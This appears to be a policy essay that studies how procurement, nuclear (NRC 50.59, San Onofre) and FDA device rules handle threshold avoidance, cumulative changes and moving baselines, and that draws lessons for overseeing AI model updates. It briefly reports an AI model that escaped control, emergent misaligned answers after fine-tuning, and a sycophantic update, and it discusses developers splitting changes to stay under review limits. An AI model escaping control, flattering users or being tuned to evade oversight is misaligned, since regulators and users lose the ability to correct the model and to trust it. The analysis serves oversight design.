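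In construction, anonymous firms' prices just below the threshold were also 8.9 percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of other firms. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because lowering an estimate makes the same price look higher. If an official lowers an estimate from 21 million to 19.9 million and the firm charges 21 million, the price looks 5.5% too high although nobody has overpaid. Palguta and Pertold accept that the contracts could have differed in underlying value, and they had no data on the quality of the work or on later renegotiation. They do not claim to have measured the total cost of the manipulation.

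The Czech government later tightened the rule by halving the construction limit in 2012 (Palguta and Pertold, 2016, *K čemu vede (ne)transparentnost veřejných zakázek?*). Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied that reform and another in 2016. They again found construction contracts concentrated just below the thresholds, so avoidance moved with the limit.

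### Evidence that discretion can help

Bunching shows that officials respond to a threshold. It doesn't show that the public loses, and in several countries it apparently didn't.

The clearest case is Italy, where a study presented on VoxEU found substantial manipulation just below thresholds, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders and had mixed effects on the discounts they offered, but the works finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. These results got worse when a reform moved the threshold and reduced manipulation, which makes it less likely that officials had simply picked easy projects for the lenient procedure.

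An earlier Italian study by Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared contracts just above and just below a threshold. According to Palguta's summary, greater discretion did not worsen outcomes and let officials choose suppliers they already knew. Such a comparison is fair only if officials have not pushed certain projects below the threshold, because then the two groups would differ before either procedure had any effect. Coviello and colleagues found no bunching in Italian building contracts, so their comparison looks sound, but the same method would have failed on the Czech data.

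In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) group Carril's work on the United States with studies that find benefits, and Szucs's work on Hungary with studies that find harm. One explanation they cite is that the result depends on the quality of a country's institutions, because honest officials use the freedom to avoid bad suppliers while corrupt ones use it to reward friends.

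A series of AI changes just below a limit is therefore a reason to inspect, but it doesn't prove danger. A developer might keep each change to 9% because approval takes two months and the changes are harmless. If inspections repeatedly find nothing wrong, the regulator should consider raising the limit or speeding up approval.

### Shaving a contract or splitting it

An official can get under a threshold by reducing the estimate for one contract or by dividing the purchase into several. Ivars and Olave Cruz call the first shifting and the second splitting. In their example, some Colombian buyers faced a threshold of $7,112 in 2019. A buyer planning a $7,250 purchase could lower the estimate to $6,900 or make two purchases of $4,000. Colombian law allows shifting but prohibits splitting.

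A chart of contract values does not reliably distinguish lowered estimates from split purchases. Suppose 100 contracts would be slightly above the threshold, and officials want to avoid it. If they lower every estimate, the 100 contracts move to just below the threshold and the total stays the same. If they split every purchase in two, 200 contracts below the threshold replace the 100 above it. A researcher could in principle detect the splitting from the higher total, but only by knowing how many contracts there would have been without the threshold.

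Splitting may not leave a spike just below the limit. Two purchases of $4,000 together exceed $7,112, but neither is close to it. Similarly, a developer with a 10% limit could raise its compute by 41% in four steps of 9%, which would bunch visibly just below the limit, or by almost as much in eight steps of 4.3%, which would not. Looking for bunching therefore misses anyone who splits a change into small enough steps.

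Colombian law sets each public body's thresholds according to its annual budget, so two bodies with nearly equal budgets can face quite different thresholds if a budget line falls between them. Ivars and Olave Cruz used the body with the higher threshold to estimate how many contracts the other would have signed without its lower one. Their data covered about 120,000 contracts by national bodies from 2018 to March 2024.

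They also looked for split purchases directly, by linking contracts from the same buyer that were of the same type and had similar dates, values and durations. At the lower threshold, officials mostly lowered their estimates slightly. At the higher threshold, which is ten times as large, splitting seemed to be the main method of manipulation. Manipulation around the lower threshold had almost no bad effects on the outcomes they measured.

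Linking contracts this way doesn't prove splitting, because two similar orders in the same month may meet two separate needs. An auditor would have to read the files to find out. A careful official can also avoid detection by varying the dates and descriptions. Linked records are still much better evidence of splitting than a spike is, because they identify particular purchases that someone can investigate.

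Ivars and Olave Cruz explain the difference between the two thresholds with a model in which every extra purchase takes the official some work, so splitting is worthwhile for a large purchase but not for a small one. Their model is deliberately simple, and the paper is still a working paper. If the reasoning holds, splitting should be very attractive at an AI developer, where an extra step may take almost no work. Requiring a short written justification for every change, even those below the threshold, would add a little work to splitting and give the regulator the records it needs to link the parts of a split change.

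An AI regulator would have to rely on such links more than procurement researchers do. The Czech construction estimate used 8,830 contracts, and a few frontier developers will not make nearly that many comparable changes. The regulator would therefore have no smooth curve to compare the changes with, but it could read all of them.

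## Nuclear plants: changes made without a licence amendment

The main US rule on changes to nuclear plants sets no limit on the cost or size of a change. A reactor's operator may replace a major component without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the effect on safety is small enough. The operator judges that effect itself, and NRC inspectors check a sample of its judgements.

The rule, section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1962. Its authorised baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the analyses showing that the plant can cope with a specified set of accidents. A change that needs approval requires an amendment to the operating licence. The NRC then publishes a notice, members of the public can request a hearing, and NRC staff write a safety evaluation.

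### Screening, evaluation and reports

The operator must first show that a change is safe through ordinary engineering work. Section 50.59 then determines only whether the NRC must approve it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft of the industry guidance known as NEI 96-07, describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, not a final determination of safety.

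Most operators first screen a change by asking whether it could harm a design function described in the report (a job that the equipment has to do), the way the plant performs that function, or an analysis showing that the function works. Equipment that is not classed as safety-related can count too. The size of the harm does not matter at this stage, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors. Fitting an equivalent spare part does not require a full evaluation, but fitting a part that makes a pump slightly less reliable does. The operator needs an amendment for any change that would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits that form part of the licence), whatever the evaluation would show.

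In the evaluation, the operator compares the change with the eight criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. A change that meets any of them needs an amendment.

| Criteria | The change would | Exception for small effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more likely | Minimal increases |
| 3 and 4 | Raise the radiation dose from an accident or malfunction | Minimal increases |
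| 5 | Create the possibility of a new type of accident | None |
| 6 | Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | None |
| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | None |
| 8 | Depart from a method of calculation used in the safety analyses | Results that are cautious or essentially the same |

An AI scheme could borrow criteria 5 and 6, which depend on what a change could cause and so cover changes of any size without a list of forbidden changes. Under such a criterion, a small fine-tuning run that created a new kind of dangerous behaviour would need approval, although somebody would have to foresee the behaviour.

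If no criterion applies, the operator may make the change. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need an amendment, and for changes to the plant it must keep that record until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. A company applying for or holding a combined construction and operating licence must report at least every six months until the NRC makes its final findings before operation. An AI regulator would need reports at least that often, because the compute used to train notable models rises 16- to 25-fold in 24 months at the growth rate cited earlier.

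### What counts as minimal

Before 1999, a change needed approval if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, operators applied for amendments for many changes that had little or no effect, and withdrew some beneficial changes to avoid the process. The NRC replaced the standard with "more than a minimal increase" and explained why in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999).

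The standard for the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions is qualitative, and the operator doesn't have to calculate anything. An increase in accident frequency is more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. The accident must also stay in its frequency class, such as events not expected during the life of the plant, though that alone is not enough. An operator could therefore make a series of changes whose effects are each too small to discern, and the eight criteria include no running total that would show the combined effect. A series of small increases in training compute raises the same problem.

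The NRC considers an increase in radiation dose minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. For some accidents, the new dose must also stay within a lower guideline set by the NRC. The NRC gave these examples, measured in rem, a unit of radiation dose. The limit is 300 rem to the thyroid in the first three and 5 rem to the whole body in the last.

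| Accident | Dose before and after the change | 10% of the margin | Guideline | Approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped or damaged fuel | 50 → 70 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Ruptured steam generator tube | 25 → 29 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Dropped or damaged fuel | 25 → 65 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, dose in the control room | 4 → 4.5 | 0.1 | None given | Yes |

The 20 rem increase in the top row needs no approval, but the half-rem increase in the bottom row does, because the control room dose is already close to its limit. The NRC had offered three definitions of a minimal increase in dose, and most commenters preferred this one. Some wanted to allow 20% of the margin, or any increase up to the limit.

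### A baseline that moves towards a limit

The baseline for each new change is the plant as it now stands, because paragraph (c)(3) of the rule counts changes made since the last update of the safety report as part of the report. The NRC wanted decisions to rest on the most complete and accurate information. This makes engineering sense, since a new pump has to work with the plant's current pipes, not its original ones. The NRC's newer Part 53 rules for reactors, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, contain a similar provision.

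A moving baseline makes splitting possible, as the NRC's third example shows. Raising the dose from 25 to 65 rem in one step needs approval. If the operator could make the same change in two independent steps, from 25 to 50 and then from 50 to 65, neither would need approval. The first step would add 25 rem, within the 27.5 allowed. The second would add 15 rem, within the 25 allowed, and the resulting dose would stay below the guideline of 75.

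The allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, which restrains a long series of steps. With a starting dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline, the dose after *n* increases of the maximum size is

300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ.

Ten such increases bring the dose to 204 rem, about eight times the original, but no number of them takes it past 300 rem. The per-change rule in the earlier AI example sets no ceiling on the total. A fixed baseline would be much stricter than either rule, allowing a total rise of 27.5 rem however many steps the operator took.

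The NRC's treatment of very small differences may leave a gap in this protection. The agency regards a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculation, so a plant whose dose is already above the guideline may go from 77 to 77.1 rem without approval. A change that brings the dose to 77.2 rem needs approval, but the example doesn't make clear whether that includes a second increase of 0.1 rem after the first.

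A moving baseline can also penalise improvements, as some commenters on the proposed rule complained in 1998. Suppose an operator improves a filter and cuts the dose from 50 rem to 30. A later change that raises the dose to 60 needs approval, because the rise of 30 rem exceeds the allowance of 27. If the operator hadn't improved the filter, it could have gone from 50 to 60 without approval.

An AI regulator could use the same formula for a test of dangerous ability. If a model scores 20% and the limit is 50%, the developer could make a change that raises the score by up to 3 percentage points, then one that raises it by up to 2.7, and so on. After ten such changes the score would be at most 39.5%, and it would never reach 50% without approval. But AI test scores vary from run to run, unlike the calculated doses that nuclear operators compare. In the earlier example of a test with 1,824 attempts,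 the margin of error was 3.2 points, so an evaluator could not reliably tell whether even the first change had stayed within its 3-point allowance.

### Linked changes and changed methods

Under the NRC's manual, an operator evaluates each part of a project separately unless the parts are interdependent, meaning "linked to each other and not separable for functional reasons". For example, the operator evaluates a new pump together with the larger power supply it needs, but evaluates a pump replacement and an unrelated valve repair separately, even if both happen during the same shutdown. Environmental regulators use broader tests for treating related projects as one.

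In 1998, commenters asked the NRC for permission to combine changes more freely, for instance whenever an operator had planned them as one project. The NRC feared that an operator could combine a harmful change with a beneficial one and conclude that the package needed no approval. The manual therefore bars operators from using one change to avoid review of another. It also requires a change to satisfy each criterion separately, so a lower dose cannot compensate for a more likely accident.

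This rule prevents the offsetting that a net total allows in European contract amendments, but it does little against splitting. Two unrelated changes that each slightly raise the likelihood of the same accident would both pass. The endorsed version of NEI 96-07 may contain a further rule for a series of minimal increases, which is worth checking before anyone copies the system.

Under a functional test, some changes to an AI training run would easily count as one, such as lengthening the run and adding data because the original dataset would otherwise run out. But if a developer lengthens the run in May to improve speed on coding tasks and adds biology data in June for a customer, these would probably count as two changes, even though both end up in the same model.

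The rule does block one two-step form of avoidance. An operator could first adopt a more favourable method of calculation and update its safety report, then show that a later change to the plant passes under the new method. The NRC prevented this by applying the rule to changes of method as well, under criterion 8. An AI developer could do the equivalent by easing an evaluation protocol before modifying the model, so a scheme that has a threshold for changes to training runs also needs one for changes to evaluation protocols.

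The baseline is the software version named in the plant's safety report. If a supplier has revised its software five times but the report still names the original version, the operator must compare the latest results with those of the original, not the fourth revision. NRC staff found that a sentence in NEI 96-07 could be read the other way (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). A later revision of the NRC's guide to the rule addresses misleading statements in that part of NEI 96-07.

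### Keeping a total of risk

The NRC has another way of judging changes when its staff review an application. This method, described in Regulatory Guide 1.174, relies on estimates of the core damage frequency (the chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor's fuel) and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The guide also appears to call for operators to track the cumulative effect of successive changes on risk, although this should be confirmed in the current text.

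A common measure makes such tracking possible. Suppose ten unrelated changes each raise the core damage frequency by 2%. Under 50.59, the operator might reasonably judge each one minimal, but a running total would show a rise of about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

Some commenters asked in 1998 to use the guide's values for 50.59 as well, but the NRC refused because the guide includes severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, which 50.59 does not cover. The NRC's manual also objects that if a change makes an accident less frequent but a safety system more likely to fail, the core damage frequency may stay the same and not show the second effect.

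A limit on total risk therefore catches small increases that add up, but it allows a decrease in one risk to offset an increase in another. Separate limits on each criterion prevent this offsetting but miss the accumulation. A regulator could use both. Nobody has a comparable estimate of an AI model's risk, and the nearest substitute would be a set of test scores, each compared with the approved version's score.

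The separation between the two nuclear methods may be weakening. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC has accepted guidelines from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria since 11 June 2026, with some clarifications. For splitting, the important detail is whether operators who use the alternative must keep a running total.

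### San Onofre's steam generators

The best-known dispute over 50.59 concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators of Unit 2 in January 2010 and those of Unit 3 in January 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water away from the steam that drives the turbine.

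Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators, which differed from the old ones. They are commonly reported to have had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350, a more corrosion-resistant alloy, and no central support column, but these details need checking. Edison also used different software for the stress calculations.

Edison wanted to avoid an amendment from the beginning. According to the environmental group Friends of the Earth, it told bidders to design the generators so that they would not need one, and required the supplier to provide an evaluation justifying replacement under 50.59. NRC staff later concluded that designing a change to stay below the threshold raises no safety or compliance concern. NEI 96-07 expressly lets an operator redesign a change so that it can proceed without approval. This is reasonable when the redesign reduces the change's effect. But when a contract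 specifies the evaluation's conclusion, the people doing the evaluation may have little reason to reach a different one.

Edison concluded in its evaluation that the replacement needed licence amendments only for two changes to the technical specifications. One concerned the inspection and repair of tubes, and the other the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. Edison applied for the amendments in June 2008, and the NRC approved them a year later. The NRC therefore reviewed these two changes but not the design of the generators. Its inspectors looked at the Unit 2 evaluation in 2009 and found nothing wrong.

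On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked, and Edison shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against each other, and Edison later found similar wear on two tubes in Unit 2. Both units were in their first period of operation with the new generators.

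The flow of water and steam around the tubes had made them vibrate, and their supports did not hold them firmly enough. Mitsubishi had miscalculated the flow in its computer models, so the generators had much less margin against vibration than it predicted. The NRC found that Edison had failed to verify the design adequately. It rated this violation as having low-to-moderate safety significance for Unit 3 and very low significance for Unit 2. In June 2013, Edison announced that it would retire both units.

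### Whether Edison needed an amendment

In November 2012, NRC inspectors found that Edison's written evaluation was inadequate. The original stress analyses had used the program ANSYS, and the new ones used ABAQUS. Edison treated the switch as a change to one element of a method, which needs no approval if the results are cautious or essentially the same. The inspectors held that the switch was a change to another method, which needs no approval only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application. Edison's evaluation had not addressed this condition.

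The inspectors called the violation minor because Edison afterwards cited examples of the NRC approving ABAQUS. But three of the examples were research reports by NRC contractors, which the NRC (2016) later said do not count as approval. It did not say that the other examples were insufficient.

A larger omission emerged after Edison had decided to close the plant, so the NRC never inspected it. Replacing the generators had also changed at least 14 calculation methods listed in the safety report, and Edison had not identified any of them as needing evaluation. The changes might all have been allowed, but no evaluation showed that they were.

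The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated how this had happened. Its report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), covered the legal question and whether a review could have found the problems. Dapas and colleagues list three issues it raised. Inspectors had missed opportunities in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. The team that investigated the leak had not documented whether Edison needed an amendment. The NRC had also been inconsistent in overseeing the plant's regular updates to its safety report, which matters because those updates change the baseline.

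Friends of the Earth argued that Edison had broken the rule by replacing the generators without an amendment. It asked the NRC to order Edison to apply for one, and to suspend Edison's licences in the meantime. The NRC rejected the petition in 2015. In *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, Dean found the requested orders moot because the reactors had closed, and concluded that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule.

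The NRC's official conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The board that reviewed the petition decided that further work was not warranted "to conclusively determine" whether the documentation problems would have required an amendment. Dean also cited the lessons-learned report in support, which he and two other officials had signed. The evidence shows that Edison's evaluation was incomplete, but not that a complete one would have required an amendment.

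### Whether a review would have found the flaw

According to Friends of the Earth, a former NRC deputy regional administrator told the Inspector General that Edison should have applied for an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the generators if Edison had applied. This is the strongest statement that an amendment was needed, but a former official made it after the leak, and Friends of the Earth was a party to the dispute.

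Dapas and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that the 50.59 evaluation had no bearing on the flaw, because Edison and Mitsubishi did not know about it. A 50.59 evaluation is not meant to verify a design, which the operator should have done beforehand. On this account, Edison would have sent the NRC the same faulty calculations if it had applied for an amendment. Questions about ABAQUS might not have helped either, since it replaced the software for stress calculations and the error was in Mitsubishi's flow models.

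That argument explains the purpose of 50.59, but it doesn't establish what a full review would have found. NRC specialists might have asked for independent flow calculations, or members of the public might have used a hearing to demand them. The report proposed changing inspection procedures to flag major modifications that might need examination by technical experts before operation, which suggests that such an examination could be useful. No one can know whether experts would have caught this error. Dean did accept that the regulations had let Edison design, install and operate the generators without prior approval, and that the NRC learned of the problem only after the leak.

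The dispute was about how to classify one large project. Edison was not found to have divided the replacement into smaller changes to avoid approval. A cumulative rule would not have resolved the dispute, because Edison's figures were wrong. Dapas and colleagues found the existing rule adequate for large components and proposed better guidance and training instead of changing it. They also noted that a project's size and complexity do not affect whether it needs an amendment.

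An AI regulator could reasonably decide differently and require an outside technical review of any very large change, even if the developer predicts no increase in risk. A developer's prediction can be as wrong as Mitsubishi's was. OpenAI's prediction was that wrong for the model that escaped in July 2026.

After the leak, Edison itself proposed another safeguard, restarting Unit 2 at no more than 70% power and inspecting the tubes again after at most 150 days. A developer could similarly be allowed to run a changed model on limited tasks for a few weeks, then test it against the approved version before using it more widely.

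## Medical devices: small design changes and pre-approved change plans

Like nuclear operators, US medical device makers can make many changes without asking the regulator, but they measure those changes from a different baseline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers to compare a changed device with the version FDA last cleared, so changes it has not reviewed don't become part of the baseline. For AI-enabled devices, FDA can also approve a set of future changes in advance.

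Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker notifies FDA and shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and FDA clears it. High-risk devices such as pacemakers go through premarket approval, which is stricter and normally requires clinical trials.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that the maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) before selling a version with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a major change in intended use. Like the nuclear rule, this one sets no limit on cost or size.

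The word "could" makes the rule stricter than it looks. The maker first assesses the risks of the change. If it finds that a significant effect is possible, it needs a new 510(k) even if all its later tests go well. Otherwise, it repeats the tests it used for the original design and reconsiders the decision if any result is unexpected.

Improvements count too, so a maker that redesigns a device to make it significantly safer will probably need clearance. Restricting how a device is used usually doesn't require clearance. For example, relabelling a single-use device as reusable probably needs a new 510(k), but relabelling a reusable device as single-use probably doesn't, because the risks of using a device once are already part of the risks of using it repeatedly. An approval for an AI model could similarly let the developer withdraw a tool from users, but not add one, without a new approval.

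The maker decides for itself whether a change crosses the threshold and keeps a written record, which FDA investigators can ask to see. The guidance covers physical and labelling changes, and FDA has separate guidance for software. Neither document is binding, but the underlying regulation is.

Industry has fought over where this threshold should be. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), FDA first tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011. Manufacturers claimed that the new version would increase the number of submissions exponentially, and Congress withdrew it in 2012. FDA finally replaced the 1997 guidance in 2017 and said it intended no significant change of policy. Developers will ask how many applications a low threshold for AI would produce, so anyone proposing one should estimate the number beforehand.

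### Comparing with the last cleared version

FDA lets a maker make several changes to a device without a new 510(k), but the maker should compare the modified device each time with the "original device", usually the one described in its most recently cleared 510(k). When the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold, the maker should submit a new 510(k). An older FDA page describes the same comparison, so the practice predates the 2017 guidance.

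Suppose the FDA clears a drug pump that delivers doses to within 2% of the setting, and the maker judges that one more percentage point of error could significantly affect safety. The maker then makes three changes to the pump.

| Change | Dose error | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the cleared version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New motor | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Softer tubing | 2.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
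| Cheaper seal | 3.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

No change comes near the limit when measured from the previous version, but the third exceeds it when measured from the cleared version. This is true whether the maker deliberately split one redesign into three or three engineers worked without knowing of each other, so FDA doesn't have to prove intent or apply an aggregation test.

The maker compares the whole changed device with the whole approved one, so it also doesn't need a common unit to measure a new motor and softer tubing. An AI developer that did the same would have to keep a copy of the approved model, which takes few resources.

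Comparing whole devices, like using a net total, can hide offsetting changes, such as a worse motor combined with better control software. FDA partly addresses this by telling makers to assess simultaneous changes separately as well as together. A new risk that would be unacceptable without countermeasures also probably requires a new 510(k), even if other aspects of the device have improved. The rule still relies heavily on the maker's judgement because it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

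When the maker does submit, it should also describe the earlier changes it made without clearance, if they concern details that the first 510(k) would have included. For example, a reworded warning belongs in the submission, but a different resistor on a circuit board doesn't. FDA therefore sees most of the accumulated changes.

Once FDA clears a new version of a device, that version becomes the baseline. The device can still move far from its first design through a series of cleared changes, and the history of heart implants shows how long such a series can get.

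### Fifty supplements per device

The threshold is lower for high-risk devices. With some exceptions, the maker needs FDA's approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, significant or not. The maker applies through a supplement to the original approval, and the amount of evidence FDA expects depends on the type of supplement.

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted the approvals of pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices from 1979 to 2012.

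| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Original approvals | 77 |
| Supplements approved | 5,829 |
| Median number of supplements per original approval | 50 (the middle half had 23 to 87) |
| Median time an approval stayed active through supplements | 15 years |
| Supplements that changed the device's design | 37% |
| 180-day supplements from 2010 to 2012 with new clinical data | 15 of 64 (23%) |

The last figure covers only 64 supplements of one type, which often involves significant design changes, so it isn't the share of all 5,829 supplements that had new human data.

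These figures imply an average of about 28 design-change supplements per original approval. Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices* adds that small changes in successive supplements can produce a device very different from the original. FDA approved every step, so the makers had not avoided the threshold. But if each review focuses on the latest change, reviewers may never compare the fiftieth version with the first. An AI regulator that reset its baseline after every approval would have the same gap, and could close it by asking for a full comparison with the first approved version at least every few years.

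Laboratory tests may be enough for a new connector, and Rome pointed out that supplements get useful technology to patients faster, so a lack of new clinical data doesn't by itself mean that the FDA was careless.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 high-risk devices of all kinds that FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. Makers had recalled 97 of them, or 26%, by the end of 2021. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall.

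Dubin and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show that the supplements caused the recalls. A widely used device may have more supplements and more recalls. Makers also have to file supplements when they repair a faulty device, so some of the causation may run the other way. And because the statistical model used the square root of the number of supplements, the 28% figure does not scale up proportionally for a device with dozens of them.

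### The Sprint Fidelis lead

The best-known device to fail after being approved this way is Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. FDA approved it through a 180-day supplement to a mid-1990s product that had at least 80 supplements by 2012. *Some Cardiac Devices Approved Without Updated Clinical Data*, a 2014 article in the trade magazine Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, reported that some recalled components had gone on sale without human trials because they were design changes to earlier products. Fidelis appears to be one of those components.

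Doctors liked the lead because it was thin. According to NEJM Clinician (2007), a digest of medical research for doctors, it became Medtronic's best-selling defibrillator lead. By March 2007 doctors were reporting fractures in an unusual place, though no more failures overall than with other leads. Medtronic recalled it that October, after surgeons had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. A fractured lead could make the defibrillator give unnecessary shocks or not work at all, and FDA reported deaths to which a fracture possibly or likely contributed.

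At the time of the recall, 97.7% of the leads were still working after 30 months, according to the VA National ICD Surveillance Center (2007), which monitors implanted defibrillators in US veterans. Medtronic's *Potential Conductor Wire Fracture* (2007), which the company has since updated, estimates that only 63.5% survive for 15 years.

The leads failed because the wires inside them broke. A full application might not have revealed this weakness either, so the failures don't show that the supplement route was the cause. If 2.3% of leads fail in 30 months, then even if the rate were constant from the start, we would expect only about one failure in a trial that followed 200 patients for six months, which would not stand out. A harder bending test might have found the flaw, but FDA could have asked for one under either route. Fidelis is therefore better evidence for monitoring products after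 release than for a stricter change threshold.

The link to a particular change is clearer for the HeartMate II, an implanted heart pump. In 2010, FDA approved a supplement to redesign the part that protects one of the pump's connections from bending. In 2012, the pump was under the most serious class of recall because such parts were coming loose. Dubin and colleagues attribute the recall to the redesign. Even in this case, the evidence points to the change but doesn't show whether a fuller review would have caught the problem.

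### Change plans for AI-enabled devices

A maker may want to retrain the AI model in its device often, but each retraining may require a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it covers how FDA reviews a plan under each route to market and when a change still requires a new submission. The details below come from the edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which divides a plan into the same three parts. They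 are worth checking against the 2025 text when drafting a plan.

| Part of the plan | What the maker writes |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the performance it should produce, how often updates will come, and whether software or people will carry them out |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the maker will release the update and inform users |
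| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks |

FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from another scanner model, and improving performance for a patient group on which the maker previously had little data.

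A maker commits to the test and the pass mark in its plan before it has the result, and it can't relax the plan if the result disappoints. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, and significant departures from it probably do too. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and FDA may seize the device.

Changes under a plan don't immediately move the baseline either. To show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, the maker must by law compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. A version with those changes can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

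Few devices have had change plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, published in December 2025, found them in 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Of the 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. No comparable count seems to be available yet for 2025 or 2026.

### Two retrainings of a patient monitor

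The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor. Its software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

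FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The maker retrains the software, and the new version gives significantly fewer false alarms but detects 89% of episodes. This change is within the plan if the test is large enough to rule out a true detection rate below 88%, which takes about 3,800 recorded episodes at the usual 95% confidence level. The maker then updates the label, informs users and files a record.

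Because the margin is measured from the original device, small losses can't build up beyond the margin. If each of five retrainings lowered sensitivity by one point, comparing each version only with the previous one would allow all five, and the monitor would end at 85%. Under the plan, the third retraining would fail at 87%.

In FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the software again. The false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but the software can now also predict that a patient will become unstable, and the maker wants to advertise this. It needs a new submission because the plan FDA agreed to did not mention prediction or include a method for testing whether the predictions were reliable. This is required even though the new ability might save lives and nothing the plan measured got worse.

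A change can also fall outside a plan because of how it is tested. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the software as its plan allows, but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This change also requires a new submission. Under the same rule, an AI developer's permission to change a model would lapse when the evaluation protocol changes.

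One maker has described an update it made under a pre-approved change plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, published in 2026, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. For subgroups of patients, however, it compared the new version with the prior one. This makes no difference if the prior version is the original, but over several updates, accuracy for one subgroup could gradually decline while the overall figures stayed on target.

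### Plans for a general-purpose model

A plan works only if the maker can specify both the changes and the acceptable results in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) criticizes a European proposal for similar plans because makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. A vaguer plan would cover more changes, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes doesn't specify how much detail is required.

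Some changes to a general-purpose model would fit a plan well. A developer's plan could allow extending a run by up to 10% of the approved compute, replacing faulty hardware, or adding newer documents from sources the regulator has accepted. It could also require the model to score within three points of the approved version on a test of hacking ability, under an unchanged protocol. Routine updates would then need no application, and their combined effect on that score could not exceed three points.

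The acceptable results are harder to specify than the changes. A monitor has one intended use, and a few measurements cover most of what matters about it. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit, so a plan with pass marks for 20 abilities does not protect against changes in any others. In the GPT-4o fine-tuning experiment, a plan could have described the 6,000 programming examples exactly, but tests of programming alone would not have revealed the misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Similarly, the sycophantic ChatGPT update passed tests that did not measure sycophancy.

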